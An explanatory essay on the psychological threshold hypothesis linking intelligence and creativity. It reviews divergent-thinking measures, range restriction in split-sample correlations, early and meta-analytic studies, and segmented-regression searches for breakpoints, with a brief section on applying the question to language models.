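# The threshold view of creativity and intelligence, and whether it applies to AI systems

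## What the threshold claim says

The threshold hypothesis in psychology is the claim that more intelligent people tend to be more creative, but only up to a certain level of intelligence, which psychologists usually put at an IQ of 120. Under this hypothesis, intelligence and creativity are uncorrelated above that level, or at least less correlated than below it. People often confuse the hypothesis with an older and more modest idea, that a person needs some intelligence to be highly creative but that even very high intelligence does not guarantee creativity.

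Psychologists have argued about these claims for more than fifty years, with only people in mind. A similar question now arises for AI systems that write text and answer questions. These systems have improved greatly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the question is whether the originality of their stories, designs and hypotheses rises with their test scores or levels off at some point. The evidence needed to answer it depends on which claim about people is applied to AI.

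### IQ and the number 120

IQ is a relative score. It describes how well someone did on a test in comparison with other people of the same age, and, as Macmillan's *Measuring Intelligence* explains, the scale typically has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Researchers who want to compare tests with different scales convert the results to z scores, which count standard deviations from the mean:

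z = (IQ − 100) / 15

An IQ of 120 is 20 points above the mean, or 1.33 standard deviations of 15 points each, so a threshold of z = 1.33 is the same as the familiar threshold of 120. An IQ of 85 is z = −1.

IQ scores follow a bell curve. About 2 percent of people score above 130, according to the textbook chapter *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient*. The same curve puts about 9 percent above the supposed threshold of 120, which is therefore well short of genius. But a random sample of 300 people would include only about 27 above the threshold, which makes it hard to say much about people in that range.

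### Creativity, divergent thinking and achievement

Most researchers count an idea or a product as creative if it is both new and useful. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, call the two requirements originality and effectiveness and report that this definition is widely accepted. A random string of letters is probably new, but it doesn't meet the definition because it is no use to anyone. A reliable recipe for bread is useful, but it doesn't qualify either because it isn't new.

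Few studies of the threshold measure creativity in this full sense. Most test divergent thinking instead, which means producing many different answers to an open question. Convergent thinking aims at a single correct answer, as in most items on an intelligence test. In a popular divergent thinking test, the Alternate Uses Task, participants have a few minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object. Researchers score the list for fluency (the number of ideas) or originality (how unusual or clever the ideas are).

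Suppose Ana and Ben each have two minutes to think of uses for a brick. Ana writes: build a wall, build a house, build a chimney, pave a path, hold a door open. Ben writes: break it in a karate demonstration, grind it into red pigment, heat it in the oven and warm a bed with it. Ana's fluency score is 5 and Ben's is 3. *The Road to Creative Achievement* (Jauk, Benedek and Neubauer, 2013) measured originality by asking participants to pick out their best ideas and having four raters score the top three from 1 to 4. Raters might give Ana's best three ideas a 1, a 1 and a 2, averaging 1.3, and Ben's a 3, a 4 and a 3, averaging 3.3. Ana would then rank as more creative on fluency, and Ben on originality.

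This matters for the threshold hypothesis because the two scores may relate to intelligence differently. Citing earlier work, Jauk and colleagues report that originality is more closely tied to intelligence, while fluency draws more on executive functioning, the mental processes people use to direct and control their thinking. A study that only counts ideas could therefore find a different curve from one that rates their originality.

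Doing well on such a test is also different from doing creative work in life. Jauk and colleagues call the ability that the tests measure creative potential, because they consider it a predictor of real-life creativity and not the thing itself. Creative achievement is the actual work, such as a published novel, a new scientific finding or a song that the person wrote. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires such as the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, which covers ten fields. Its music scale runs from 0 points for someone with no training or recognized talent to 7 for someone whose compositions a national publication has reviewed.

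Scores for potential form a bell curve, while scores for achievement are lopsided, with most people near the bottom and a few far out at the top. Neither score predicts the other especially well. Jauk and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) that put the correlation between them at 0.22. Squaring that number shows that about 5 percent of the variation in one goes with variation in the other.

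So we could not infer a bend for composers and inventors from a bend in the curve for the Alternate Uses Task. There is some reason to expect a difference. Jauk and colleagues point out that creative work in life takes planning and elaboration over a long time. Higher intelligence could keep helping with such work at levels where it no longer helps with a two-minute listing task. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) treats creativity as the ability to produce divergent ideas and uses "creativity" and "divergent thinking" interchangeably. Its conclusions are therefore best read as being about creative potential.

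### Three claims and three scatterplots

Weiss and colleagues distinguish three claims about intelligence and creativity. Each predicts a different pattern in a scatterplot where each dot is a person, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and creativity on the vertical axis.

The simplest claim is that creativity rises with intelligence at a constant rate. If each person is a dot on a plot of the two, the dots then gather around a straight line. If they gather closely, two corners of the plot are nearly empty, because hardly anyone combines low intelligence with high creativity or high intelligence with low creativity.

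The next claim is that intelligence is a necessary but not sufficient condition for creativity. It goes back to J. P. Guilford, the psychologist who devised many of the early tests of divergent thinking, or "divergent production" as he called it. In 1967 Guilford wrote that high IQ "is not a sufficient condition" for high divergent-production ability but that "it is almost a necessary condition", in the words that Weiss and colleagues quote. On this view people of low intelligence are confined to low creativity, while people of high intelligence may be found anywhere from the bottom to the top. The dots fill a triangle. Only the upper-left corner, where low intelligence would meet high creativity, is empty. (The "almost" presumably leaves room for a few stray dots there.)

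*Relation of Divergent-Production Abilities to Verbal and Non-Verbal IQS* (Guilford, 1975) describes plots with such triangles, in which some students with high IQs had very low scores for divergent production, but no students with low IQs had very high ones. The scores also spread out more widely as IQ went up. Guilford's explanation was that a low IQ indicates a shortage of verbal information in memory, which sets an upper limit on what a person can produce. Someone who knows little about bricks, heat and pigment has less to work with, but someone who knows a lot may not use it. This explanation fits the finding that triangles turned up most often when both the IQ test and the divergent-production test were verbal. But the data came from 190 children in four groups, and Guilford admitted that the samples were smaller than one would like.

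Researchers have since developed a method for detecting necessary conditions. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How does NCA work?*, the method looks for an empty space in the upper-left corner of the plot and draws a line, called the ceiling, between that space and the dots.

According to the threshold hypothesis, average creativity rises with intelligence up to some level, after which the relation weakens or disappears. In the strong form, extra intelligence above that level brings no extra creativity on average. In the weak form, it still brings some, but less than it does below the threshold, so a person with an IQ of 140 should still, on average, be more creative than a person with an IQ of 120. Some writers go further than the strong form. The review *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the hypothesis as holding that,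 beyond a certain level, the positive relation either does not persist or turns negative.

Weiss and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason to expect a bend and found little. The best candidate they discuss is Spearman's law of diminishing returns, according to which different mental abilities correlate less strongly among more able people. Applied to creativity, the idea would be that intelligence helps people use basic skills such as long-term memory, but that more intelligence no longer helps once they have reached an advanced level. This might make a gradual flattening plausible, but it gives no reason to expect a break at a particular point, and Weiss and colleagues found nothing in the literature that would fix that point at 120 in advance.

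### A triangle without a bend

The triangle and the bend are different, although in both the link between intelligence and creativity seems to weaken at high intelligence. The table illustrates the difference with invented creativity scores for three people at each of four IQ levels, under each of the three claims.

| IQ | Straight line | Triangle | Bend at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1, 2, 3 (average 2) | 0, 1, 2 (average 1) | 1, 2, 3 (average 2) |
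| 100 | 2, 3, 4 (average 3) | 0, 2, 4 (average 2) | 2, 3, 4 (average 3) |
| 120 | 3, 4, 5 (average 4) | 0, 3, 6 (average 3) | 3, 4, 5 (average 4) |
| 140 | 4, 5, 6 (average 5) | 0, 4, 8 (average 4) | 3, 4, 5 (average 4) |

In the triangle column, every IQ level includes someone who scores 0, even 140, so a high IQ does not guarantee a high score. The best score rises from 2 to 8, so a high score requires a high IQ. The average still rises by exactly one point at each step, including from 120 to 140, so it has no bend.

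The line can also bend when the corner for low IQ and high creativity isn't empty, so neither claim implies the other. If one of the three people at IQ 80 in the bend column scored 6 and the other two scored 0, the average there would still be 2 and the line would still bend at 120, but that corner would contain the most creative person in the column.

The triangle has a further consequence, and it causes trouble for anyone who states the threshold hypothesis in terms of correlations. Across the six people at IQ 80 and 100 in the triangle column, the correlation between IQ and creativity is 0.36. Across the six people at 120 and 140 it is 0.17. The correlation has fallen by half although the average climbs at the same rate throughout. This happens because a correlation depends on the scatter as well as on the slope:

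r = b × (spread of IQ) / (spread of creativity)

Here r is the correlation and b is the slope, the points of creativity gained per point of IQ. The slope and the spread of IQ are the same in both groups, but the spread of creativity scores roughly doubles in the upper one, which cuts r in half. Guilford warned that the ordinary correlation coefficient may be inaccurate when a plot is triangular. A triangular plot is enough to make the hypothesis true if it means only that IQ and creativity are less correlated above 120. But if it means that intelligence makes less difference to creativity above 120, one has to look at the slope.

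### No guarantee and no further gain

The claim that very high intelligence does not guarantee creativity sounds similar to the claim that increases in IQ above 120 bring no further gain in creativity, but the first is much weaker.

High intelligence does not guarantee creativity if some very intelligent people are not creative. Such people will exist unless the correlation between the two is perfect, and it is far from perfect. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 112 studies that estimated the correlation at 0.25, which leaves about 94 percent of the variation in creativity unaccounted for by intelligence. The claim that there is no guarantee is therefore true whether a plot of the two forms a triangle or scatters loosely around a straight line.

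To show that there is no further gain above an IQ of 120, one must show that people with IQs of 130 or 140 are, on average, no more creative than people with an IQ of 120. Finding uncreative people with high IQs is not evidence for this. The triangle column includes one at IQ 140, yet people at that level are still more creative on average than those at 120. But if creativity does stop rising at 120, and not everyone at 120 is highly creative, then higher intelligence cannot guarantee high creativity.

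Researchers move easily from the weak statement to the strong one. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* describes the hypothesis as the view that high intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for high creativity, then reports that this has led to the prediction that intelligence has no further influence above about 120. The prediction does not follow, as the triangle column shows. Chiang and colleagues likewise introduce the hypothesis as the assumption that at least above-average intelligence is necessary for high creativity, but then test whether the slope changes. The review of scientific expertise mentions scholars who, in connection with the threshold, cite Lewis Terman's long study of gifted children as a sign that high aptitude does not guarantee eminence later in life. That may well be so, but it does not settle whether creativity continues to rise with intelligence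 above 120.

Guilford did not make this inference, and he later rejected the idea of a threshold while still reporting triangular plots. Weiss and colleagues think it was simply an error to turn his claim into the threshold hypothesis. In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues also separate the two claims and treat necessity as a hypothesis that needs its own test.

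### Carrying the claims over to language models

Stating the question for machines requires a few terms. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write and solve problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. General capability is a model's overall performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the nearest counterpart to intelligence in the human studies. An LLM (large language model) judge is a language model that scores other models' output. Post-training is training after the text-prediction stage that makes a model follow instructions, suit human preferences or reason better.

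In the scatterplot each dot is now a model, with general capability on the horizontal axis and a creativity score on the vertical. The straight line, the triangle and the bend still make sense, but the number 120 does not, because an IQ of 120 locates a person among others of the same age and language models have no such reference population. A researcher can compute a z score for a model, but it only shows where that model stands among those the researcher included, and adding ten weaker models would change it. A study of language models can therefore look for an empty corner or a change of slope, but it cannot test whether either occurs at an IQ of 120.

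## Early studies and the comparison of groups above and below IQ 120

The threshold hypothesis has its background in research on American schoolchildren in the early 1960s. Educational researchers began giving pupils both IQ tests and Guilford's tests of divergent thinking to see whether the two identified the same children. The study that attracted the most attention was *Creativity and Intelligence* (1962), by the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Philip Jackson. Callaway's 1968 doctoral thesis, *A Study of the Relationship of a Holistic Conception of Creativity*, describes the study and how other researchers received it.

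### Getzels and Jackson's two groups

Getzels and Jackson studied 449 adolescents at a private high school in the Chicago area. They had the students' IQ scores and gave them five divergent thinking tests like Guilford's. They then selected a "highly intelligent" group of 28 students who scored in the top fifth on IQ but not on the creativity tests, and a "highly creative" group of 26 who scored in the top fifth on the creativity tests but not on IQ. They left out students in the top fifth on both, although they remarked that there were many.

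The mean IQ was 150 in the highly intelligent group, 127 in the highly creative group and 132 in the whole sample. On school achievement tests, the highly intelligent students did better than the school as a whole. The highly creative students did as well as the highly intelligent ones, even though their mean IQ was 23 points lower than that group's and 5 points lower than the school's. Getzels and Jackson concluded that their creativity tests measured abilities that matter for school work and that IQ tests miss.

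Even the group with the lower scores had a mean IQ of about 127, and there was no group of students with ordinary IQs to compare them with. A threshold requires intelligence to matter more below some level than above it, and a study of such able students can't show what happens below. The result is therefore not good evidence that an IQ of about 127 is enough and that another 23 points make no difference. Getzels and Jackson were also comparing the groups' school achievement, not their creativity, and had fixed the difference in creativity themselves when they chose the groups.

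Their choice of groups also hid the students who were high in both intelligence and creativity. Several reviewers complained about this. One, William Coffman, had the impression that some of the most convincing "creative" responses in the book came from students who scored high on both.

If anything, the correlations in the book are evidence against a threshold. The British psychologist Cyril Burt noted that all five creativity tests correlated positively with IQ, two of them at 0.37 or 0.38. Getzels and Jackson called these figures "fairly low", but they are higher than the average of 0.25 in a later meta-analysis. The school's mean IQ was 132, so most students were probably above 120, yet divergent thinking still tended to rise with IQ. Burt also doubted the measurements, partly because the students had not all taken the same IQ test. In addition, the creativity tests did not correlate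 much more strongly with each other than with IQ, so it is uncertain that they measured a single ability.

### Torrance and the role of the school's average IQ

The psychologist E. Paul Torrance tried to replicate the result in eight samples, using tests that he and his staff had adapted from Guilford's. According to Callaway, Torrance found substantially the same thing in six. Torrance also reported that in most of the samples, selecting gifted pupils by intelligence alone would miss about 70 percent of the most creative fifth.

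An ordinary weak correlation is enough to produce that figure, so it is not evidence that creativity and intelligence become less related at high IQ. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line with a correlation of 0.25, selecting the top fifth by IQ misses 69 percent of the top fifth in creativity.

Torrance's explanation of the two exceptions is closer to a threshold because it makes the result depend on the level of intelligence, which Getzels and Jackson's own comparison had not done. The average IQ in those two schools was lower than in his other samples, and he suggested that Getzels and Jackson's result may occur only when the average IQ of the whole school is "rather high" and teachers give pupils a chance to use creative thinking as they learn. But he gave no number for "rather high", and he suspected that teachers in the two exceptional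 schools relied mainly on authority. Differences in teaching could therefore explain the exceptions as well as differences in IQ could.

Some researchers were already using an IQ of 120 to define a group of bright children. In 1962 Vera Miller reported on 166 children who had all scored 120 or higher. If the threshold hypothesis were right, intelligence should have had little or no relation to creativity among them. But Miller concluded that intelligence had some correlation with giftedness in all the areas examined, including writing, drama and music, though not every bright child had talent. She also found a correlation of only 0.09 between ratings of the children's creative writing and their scores on two of Getzels and Jackson's tests, so even a clear result about such tests might not apply to creative writing.

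### Guilford and Christensen's plots

Guilford returned to the question with Paul Christensen in 1973, in *The One-Way Relation between Creative Potential and IQ*. Weiss and colleagues report that they plotted scores on 45 tests of divergent production, taken from two studies, against IQ. Most of the plots were triangular, including 20 of the 25 for tests of verbal meaning.

Guilford and Christensen nevertheless concluded that there was "no evidence to support a threshold hypothesis". They looked for a break in the regression line, which tracks average creativity as IQ increases, and found none in any of the plots. Creativity rose gradually across the whole IQ range. Their data therefore resembled the triangle in the earlier table.

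Judging a scatterplot by eye is partly subjective, and a modest bend is hard to see. But Guilford and Christensen were at least right to look for a bend, while many later researchers compared correlations instead.

### Splitting a sample at IQ 120

The comparison of correlations has the longest history of any method in this field. A researcher who uses it goes through four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff, usually an IQ of 120.
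2. Test everyone's intelligence and creativity, then divide the sample into people below the cutoff and people above it.
3. Calculate the correlation between intelligence and creativity separately in each group.
4. Compare the two correlations, and count a lower correlation in the upper group, or none at all, as support for the threshold.

The main defect of comparing the correlation between IQ and creativity above and below 120 as a test of the threshold hypothesis is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when only a narrow band of one variable is examined. People above 120 differ much less in IQ than people below it, because most of them are only slightly above the line. IQ therefore explains less of the variation in creativity among them, and the correlation falls even if each extra point of IQ goes with the same increase in creativity as it does below 120.

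To see how large the effect is, suppose that creativity rises with IQ along a straight line, that both follow a bell curve, and that their correlation in the whole population is 0.30. If both are expressed as z scores, the slope is also 0.30, so people one standard deviation higher in IQ are on average 0.30 standard deviations higher in creativity. The remaining variation in creativity is unrelated to IQ. It makes up 1 − 0.30², or 0.91, of the total variance and is equally large at every level of IQ.

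The correlation within any group selected by IQ is then:

r(group) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of IQ in the group divided by the standard deviation of IQ in the population. The formula comes from putting the group's standard deviations into the earlier formula for a correlation, which is the slope times the standard deviation of IQ divided by the standard deviation of creativity.

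For a bell curve cut at z = 1.33, u is 0.41 above the cut and 0.85 below it. The correlation above 120 is therefore

0.30 × 0.41 / √(0.91 + 0.09 × 0.41²) = 0.13

and the correlation below 120 is

0.30 × 0.85 / √(0.91 + 0.09 × 0.85²) = 0.26.

| | Below IQ 120 | Above IQ 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 91% | 9% |
| Standard deviation of IQ | 12.8 points | 6.1 points |
| Average gain in creativity per 15 IQ points | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD |
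| Correlation between IQ and creativity | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The correlation is half as large above 120 as below it, even though the relationship between intelligence and creativity doesn't change at 120. The drop comes entirely from splitting the population far above its average IQ. If the researcher had split the same population at 100, the correlation would have been 0.19 in both halves.

A researcher who finds a lower correlation above 120 should therefore check whether it is lower than a straight-line relationship would produce. In the example, that means comparing it with 0.13 rather than 0.26. Comparing the slopes is simpler, because range restriction does not change them. If the threshold hypothesis is defined only as a weaker correlation above 120, an ordinary straight-line relationship satisfies it.

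### Too few people above the line

The small number of people above 120 makes the problem worse. In one sample of 456 people that Weiss and colleagues analyzed, only 47 scored above z = 1.33. In a group of 47, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, meaning that one this large would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the true correlation were zero. If the true correlation above 120 were 0.13, as in the example, about six out of seven samples of 47 would not show a significant correlation. Among the other 409 people, a true correlation of 0.26 would almost always produce a significant result.

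So a researcher could easily report a significant correlation below 120 and no significant correlation above it even when the relation is a straight line. To claim that the two correlations differ, the researcher has to test the difference itself. With groups of 409 and 47, the correlations would need to differ by about 0.3 for that test to be significant, so it would usually miss a real fall from 0.26 to zero. Researchers who only compare significance in the two groups therefore tend to find thresholds that don't exist, and when the upper group is small, they also have difficulty confirming a real one.

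Weiss and colleagues list further weaknesses. Intelligence tests contain few items hard enough to separate very able people, so scores are less precise at the top, which can further weaken the correlation there. The split also throws away information, because it treats people with IQs of 121 and 150 as alike but separates people with IQs of 119 and 121, who may differ only by measurement error. Because no theory fixes the cutoff at 120, a researcher who finds nothing there can try other cutoffs until one gives the desired result.

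### Studies for and against a threshold

Five studies that compared people of higher and lower intelligence had mixed results. Fuchs-Beauchamp, Karnes and Johnson (1993) and Cho and colleagues (2010) reported a threshold at an IQ of 120. Sligh, Conners and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), Holling and Kuhn (2008), and Preckel, Holling and Wiese in *Relationship of intelligence and creativity in gifted and non-gifted students* (2006) did not. The details in the table come from the overview by Weiss and colleagues.

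| Study | Participants | Creativity measure | Method | Threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs-Beauchamp and colleagues | 496 preschoolers | Thinking Creatively in Action and Movement | Two correlations | Yes, at 120 |
| Cho and colleagues | 352 young adults | Torrance Test | Two correlations | Yes, at 120 |
| Sligh and colleagues | 88 college students | Finke Creative Invention Task | Two correlations | No |
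| Preckel and colleagues | 1,328 students | Berlin Intelligence Structure Test | Two correlations and a factor model | No |
| Holling and Kuhn | 1,070 students | Berlin Intelligence Structure Test | Factor model | No |

Both studies that found a threshold simply compared the correlation between intelligence and creativity below IQ 120 with the correlation above it. The correlation would be lower above 120 even if the relationship were linear, because IQ varies less in that group. A drop therefore supports a threshold only if it is larger than this range restriction would cause. In a representative sample, the correlation would have to fall by clearly more than half.

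The negative results are not equally strong. Sligh and colleagues had only 88 participants. Even if exactly half of them had been above the cutoff, the two correlations would have had to differ by more than 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so the failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The studies by Preckel and colleagues and by Holling and Kuhn are more informative. Both were much larger and deliberately included far more highly intelligent students than a random sample would (those with IQs above 120 in the first study and above 130 in the second). Weiss and colleagues point out that neither study found a threshold even though both had plenty of people above the proposed one, so a shortage of such people doesn't explain these two results.

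Holling and Kuhn's result, however, is less direct evidence against a threshold than it appears. They used a factor model, which treats scores on several tasks as signs of an ability that cannot be observed directly. Such a model can show whether divergent thinking tasks are related to one another in the same way among gifted and other students. According to Weiss and colleagues, it doesn't directly examine how strongly creativity correlates with intelligence. If the tasks are related in the same way in both groups, a sharp change at high IQ is less plausible but still possible. Preckel and colleagues also compared the correlations, so their result is stronger evidence against a threshold.

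Other studies are split in the same way. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* cites Schubert (1973) as supporting the threshold view and Runco and Albert (1986) as opposing it. Counting studies on each side doesn't help much, though, because the most common method can suggest a threshold even when the relationship between intelligence and creativity is linear.

### Comparing averages instead of correlations

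Some researchers have compared the average creativity of more and less intelligent groups. They avoid the problem with correlations this way, but they usually answer a different question.

For example, Callaway tested 180 eleventh-grade students who read at least two years above grade level, excluded those with IQs between 115 and 130, and compared the rest. The 59 students in the upper group had a mean IQ of 137, and the 60 in the lower group had a mean of 112. Callaway measured six personality traits that researchers associate with creativity, such as originality, rather than divergent thinking. The upper group scored significantly higher on all six traits. But the groups lie on opposite sides of 120, so the upper group would have scored higher even if creativity stopped rising at 120.

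A much larger comparison has the same limitation. Abdulla Alabbasi, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Divergent Thinking in Gifted and Nongifted Students*, pooled 54 studies with 12,526 participants. Gifted students scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on divergent thinking than other students.

The size of the gap gives a rough clue. Suppose "gifted" means an IQ above 130 and the slope is 0.30, as in the earlier example. Gifted students should be about 0.7 standard deviations ahead if creativity keeps rising at the same rate above 120, but only about 0.4 ahead if it levels off there. The observed gap is closer to 0.7. This is weak evidence, however, because the studies define giftedness in different ways. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues note that some conceptions of giftedness include creativity, and choosing students partly for their creativity would widen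 the gap whether or not there is a threshold. Finding out whether creativity keeps rising would require comparing groups that are all above 120, such as students with IQs around 125 and around 145.

### The correlation across many studies

Two meta-analyses estimated the overall correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking. In 2005 Kyung Hee Kim put it at 0.17, which means that the two share about 3 percent of their variance. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and estimated it at 0.25, the figure that Chiang and colleagues cite.

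The increase from 0.17 to 0.25 does not mean that newer studies found a stronger relation. Gerwig and colleagues compared studies published up to 2004 with later ones and found no significant difference. What changed was the treatment of measurement error. People's scores on any test vary partly by chance, and this weakens the correlation between two tests. Kim used the correlations as reported, but Gerwig and colleagues corrected them with the formula

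r(corrected) = r / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

where a reliability of 1 would mean a test without random error. When a study reported no reliability, they used 0.78 for divergent thinking and 0.79 for intelligence. With these values, a reported correlation of 0.19 becomes 0.19 / √(0.78 × 0.79), or 0.24. And 0.19 is what Gerwig and colleagues found for studies from Kim's period before the correction, which is close to Kim's own figure.

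The correlation with intelligence also depends on how researchers measure divergent thinking. It was 0.20 for fluency and 0.31 for originality. When researchers told participants to be creative, it was 0.34 if they scored the answers for originality and 0.17 if they only counted the ideas. The highest correlation, 0.37, was for scores that combine several aspects of divergent thinking, but Gerwig and colleagues found that other differences between the studies could partly explain it.

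The correlation also varied with the setting. It was 0.27 under ordinary test conditions, but 0.07, not significantly different from zero, when researchers presented the tasks as a game, usually without a time limit. One possible reason is that some participants try less hard in a game, though Gerwig and colleagues caution that the definition of "game-like" varied greatly between studies.

In Gerwig and colleagues' model, the correlation between intelligence and creativity is 0.34 for an all-male sample and 0.17 for an all-female sample. They tentatively suggest that males vary more in both intelligence and creativity scores, which would strengthen the correlation among them. If they are right, range restriction can produce a gap as large as the one in the example of the split at 120, even when no threshold separates the two groups.

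Studies with broader measures report stronger relations than either meta-analysis. Weiss and colleagues cite recent estimates between 0.40 and 0.51, mostly from work that used a broad set of tests. Some researchers estimate the relation between underlying abilities instead of correlating the raw scores, which removes more of the random error and of the effects specific to single tasks. According to Gerwig and colleagues, Paul Silvia used this approach in 2008 to reanalyze data from 151 children and obtained a correlation of 0.22. Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan had reported only 0.09 from the same data in 1965, which helped persuade psychologists that creativity and intelligence were separate.

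### What the meta-analyses say about a threshold

Kim also tested the threshold directly and found a correlation of 0.235 below an IQ of 120 and 0.201 above it. The difference was not statistically significant. Kim then compared four IQ bands, with boundaries at 100, 120 and 135, and found mixed results.

Range restriction should make the correlation above IQ 120 smaller than the one below it. If the relation were linear and the correlation below 120 were 0.235, the correlation above 120 in a representative population would be only about 0.11. Kim found 0.201, nearly twice that, so the relation among highly intelligent people looks, if anything, stronger than a linear relation would predict.

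But this comparison is weak evidence for or against a threshold, because meta-analysts usually know only the average IQ of each sample, and samples with different averages contain many people with the same IQs. If one sample has a mean of 118 and another a mean of 122, both with a standard deviation of 15, the two distributions overlap by about 89 percent. Assigning them to opposite sides of the threshold does not separate people below 120 from people above it. The samples may also differ in instructions, scoring or age, all of which affected the correlation in the 2021 analysis.

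For this reason, Gerwig and colleagues decided not to test the threshold. They argued that testing it requires studies designed for the purpose, with analyses of individual people's scores. One such analysis is segmented regression, which estimates from the data where a bend occurs, if there is one.

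## Searching the data for a breakpoint

In segmented regression, a researcher fits two straight lines that meet at some IQ and estimates that point from the data instead of fixing it at 120. Because the method compares slopes, it avoids the problem of range restriction. Epidemiologists use the same technique to find the dose at which a harmful exposure begins to affect health. In *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply it to the threshold hypothesis.

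### The equation and the search

The equation for a line with one breakpoint is:

creativity = a + b × IQ + c × max(IQ − ψ, 0)

Here ψ (psi) is the breakpoint. The last term is zero for people below the breakpoint, and for everyone else it depends on how many points above the breakpoint they score. The slope is b below the breakpoint and b + c above it, so c is the change in slope. If the relation is a straight line, c is zero. The threshold hypothesis predicts that b is positive and c is negative. Its strong form predicts that the line is flat above ψ (c = −b), and its weak form predicts that the line still rises there, but less steeply.

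Suppose that the number of ideas people produce follows this equation:

ideas = 1 + 0.10 × IQ − 0.08 × max(IQ − 110, 0)

Someone with an IQ of 90 should produce 1 + 9 = 10 ideas, someone with an IQ of 110 should produce 1 + 11 = 12, and someone with an IQ of 130 should produce 1 + 13 − 0.08 × 20 = 12.4. An extra 20 IQ points predicts two more ideas below the breakpoint but only 0.4 more above it, so this would be a weak threshold at 110.

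A breakpoint is a threshold only if the slope falls there. The online supplement *R preliminaries* simulates 500 people whose scores form a triangle, and segmented regression finds a breakpoint at an IQ of 91. But the slope nearly quadruples there, which is the opposite of what the threshold hypothesis predicts.

For any given ψ, finding the best values of a, b and c is ordinary regression, so the simplest search is to try many values of ψ and keep the one that leaves the smallest errors. The software that most of these researchers used has a quicker method. The researcher supplies a guess for ψ, and the program fits separate lines to the people below and above it. These lines usually don't meet at the guess, so the program moves the guess to the IQ where they cross and repeats this until the guess stops moving.

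This kind of search can return a breakpoint even when the true relation is a straight line. Chance makes any scatterplot bend a little, and the search finds the place where it bends most. An ordinary significance test of c is then too lenient, because it assumes the researcher chose the breakpoint before seeing the data. Vanhove (2014), in *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models*, makes this point about a similar debate over whether the effect of age on second-language learning changes at some age. If seven independent tests each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30 percent. Tests at neighboring breakpoints share most of their data, so the real inflation is smaller but still present.

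The Davies test corrects for searching many possible breakpoints. The researcher calculates the change in slope at several evenly spaced points, usually between the 5th and 95th percentiles of IQ, and takes the most extreme result. The test then estimates how often a result that extreme would appear anywhere in that range if the slope were constant. A significant result is evidence that the slope changes, but not that the change is abrupt, that it happens exactly at the estimated breakpoint, or that intelligence makes no difference above it.

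Segmented regression also assumes that creativity scores are equally spread out at every IQ level. Guilford's triangular scatterplots violate that assumption, and Weiss and colleagues complain that researchers often don't report whether they checked it.

### Three breakpoints in one group of adults

Jauk and colleagues tested 297 German-speaking adults aged 18 to 55, recruited through a local newspaper and university mailing lists. The participants' mean IQ was 107. They had two minutes for each of six tasks. In three tasks they came up with unusual uses for a can, a knife and a hairdryer, and in the other three they answered questions such as what can make noise. Four raters scored every idea for creativity from 1 to 4.

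Jauk and colleagues calculated a fluency score and two originality scores from the same answers. The lenient score averages the ratings of the two ideas that the participant considered best in each task. The strict score averages the ratings of all the participant's ideas, so a person needs a series of original ideas to do well. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on their creative achievements in eight fields, including literature, cooking and science.

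| Score | Breakpoint (IQ) | Davies test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 86.09 | Significant |
| Originality of the two best ideas | 104.00 | Significant |
| Average originality of all ideas | 119.60 | Not significant |
| Creative achievement | None found | – |

The paper's abstract rounds the breakpoints to 85, 100 and 120. Jauk and colleagues suggest that producing many ideas of any quality takes the least intelligence, producing two original ideas takes more, and producing many original ideas takes the most. This is plausible and could explain why earlier researchers who used different measures disagreed.

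But the breakpoint that matches the traditional 120 failed the Davies test. Jauk and colleagues accept it anyway, because it meets the strictest criterion that Karwowski and Gralewski proposed for comparing correlations: a significant correlation below the threshold, no significant correlation above it, and a significant difference between the two. This criterion has the same problems as the older method. The overall correlation between IQ and average originality in these data is 0.35, according to *R preliminaries*. If the relation were a straight line, range restriction alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.28 below an IQ of 119.6 and 0.17 above it. Only 60 participants had IQs above 120, and in a group of that size a correlation of 0.17 is not significant.

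With these group sizes, the correlations would have to differ by about 0.3 for the difference to be significant, and range restriction does not so easily explain a difference that large. However, the search chose 119.6 because the slopes on either side of it differed most, so an ordinary test at that point is too lenient, for the reason Vanhove gives. The Davies test, which allows for the search, found no significant change in slope.

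The fluency breakpoint, at an IQ of 86, passed the Davies test but depends on few people. If IQ followed a bell curve in this sample, only about 22 participants scored below the breakpoint. The correlation among them was 0.56, but with so few people the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.8. The breakpoint at 104 has better support, with about 120 participants below it and 175 above.

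That was also the only breakpoint with enough people on both sides for Jauk and colleagues to examine personality. Above 104, openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and imagination) predicted who had the more original ideas, while below 104, less conscientious people scored higher. They conclude that personality becomes more predictive once a person has enough intelligence, but the results are stronger evidence that different traits matter above and below 104 than that personality generally matters more above it.

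Creative achievement rose linearly with intelligence across the whole range, as Jauk and colleagues had predicted, with a correlation of 0.28. Because 60 people scored above 120 and achievement scores were very skewed, the analysis could have missed a moderate flattening, but it showed no sign of the early plateau found for fluency.

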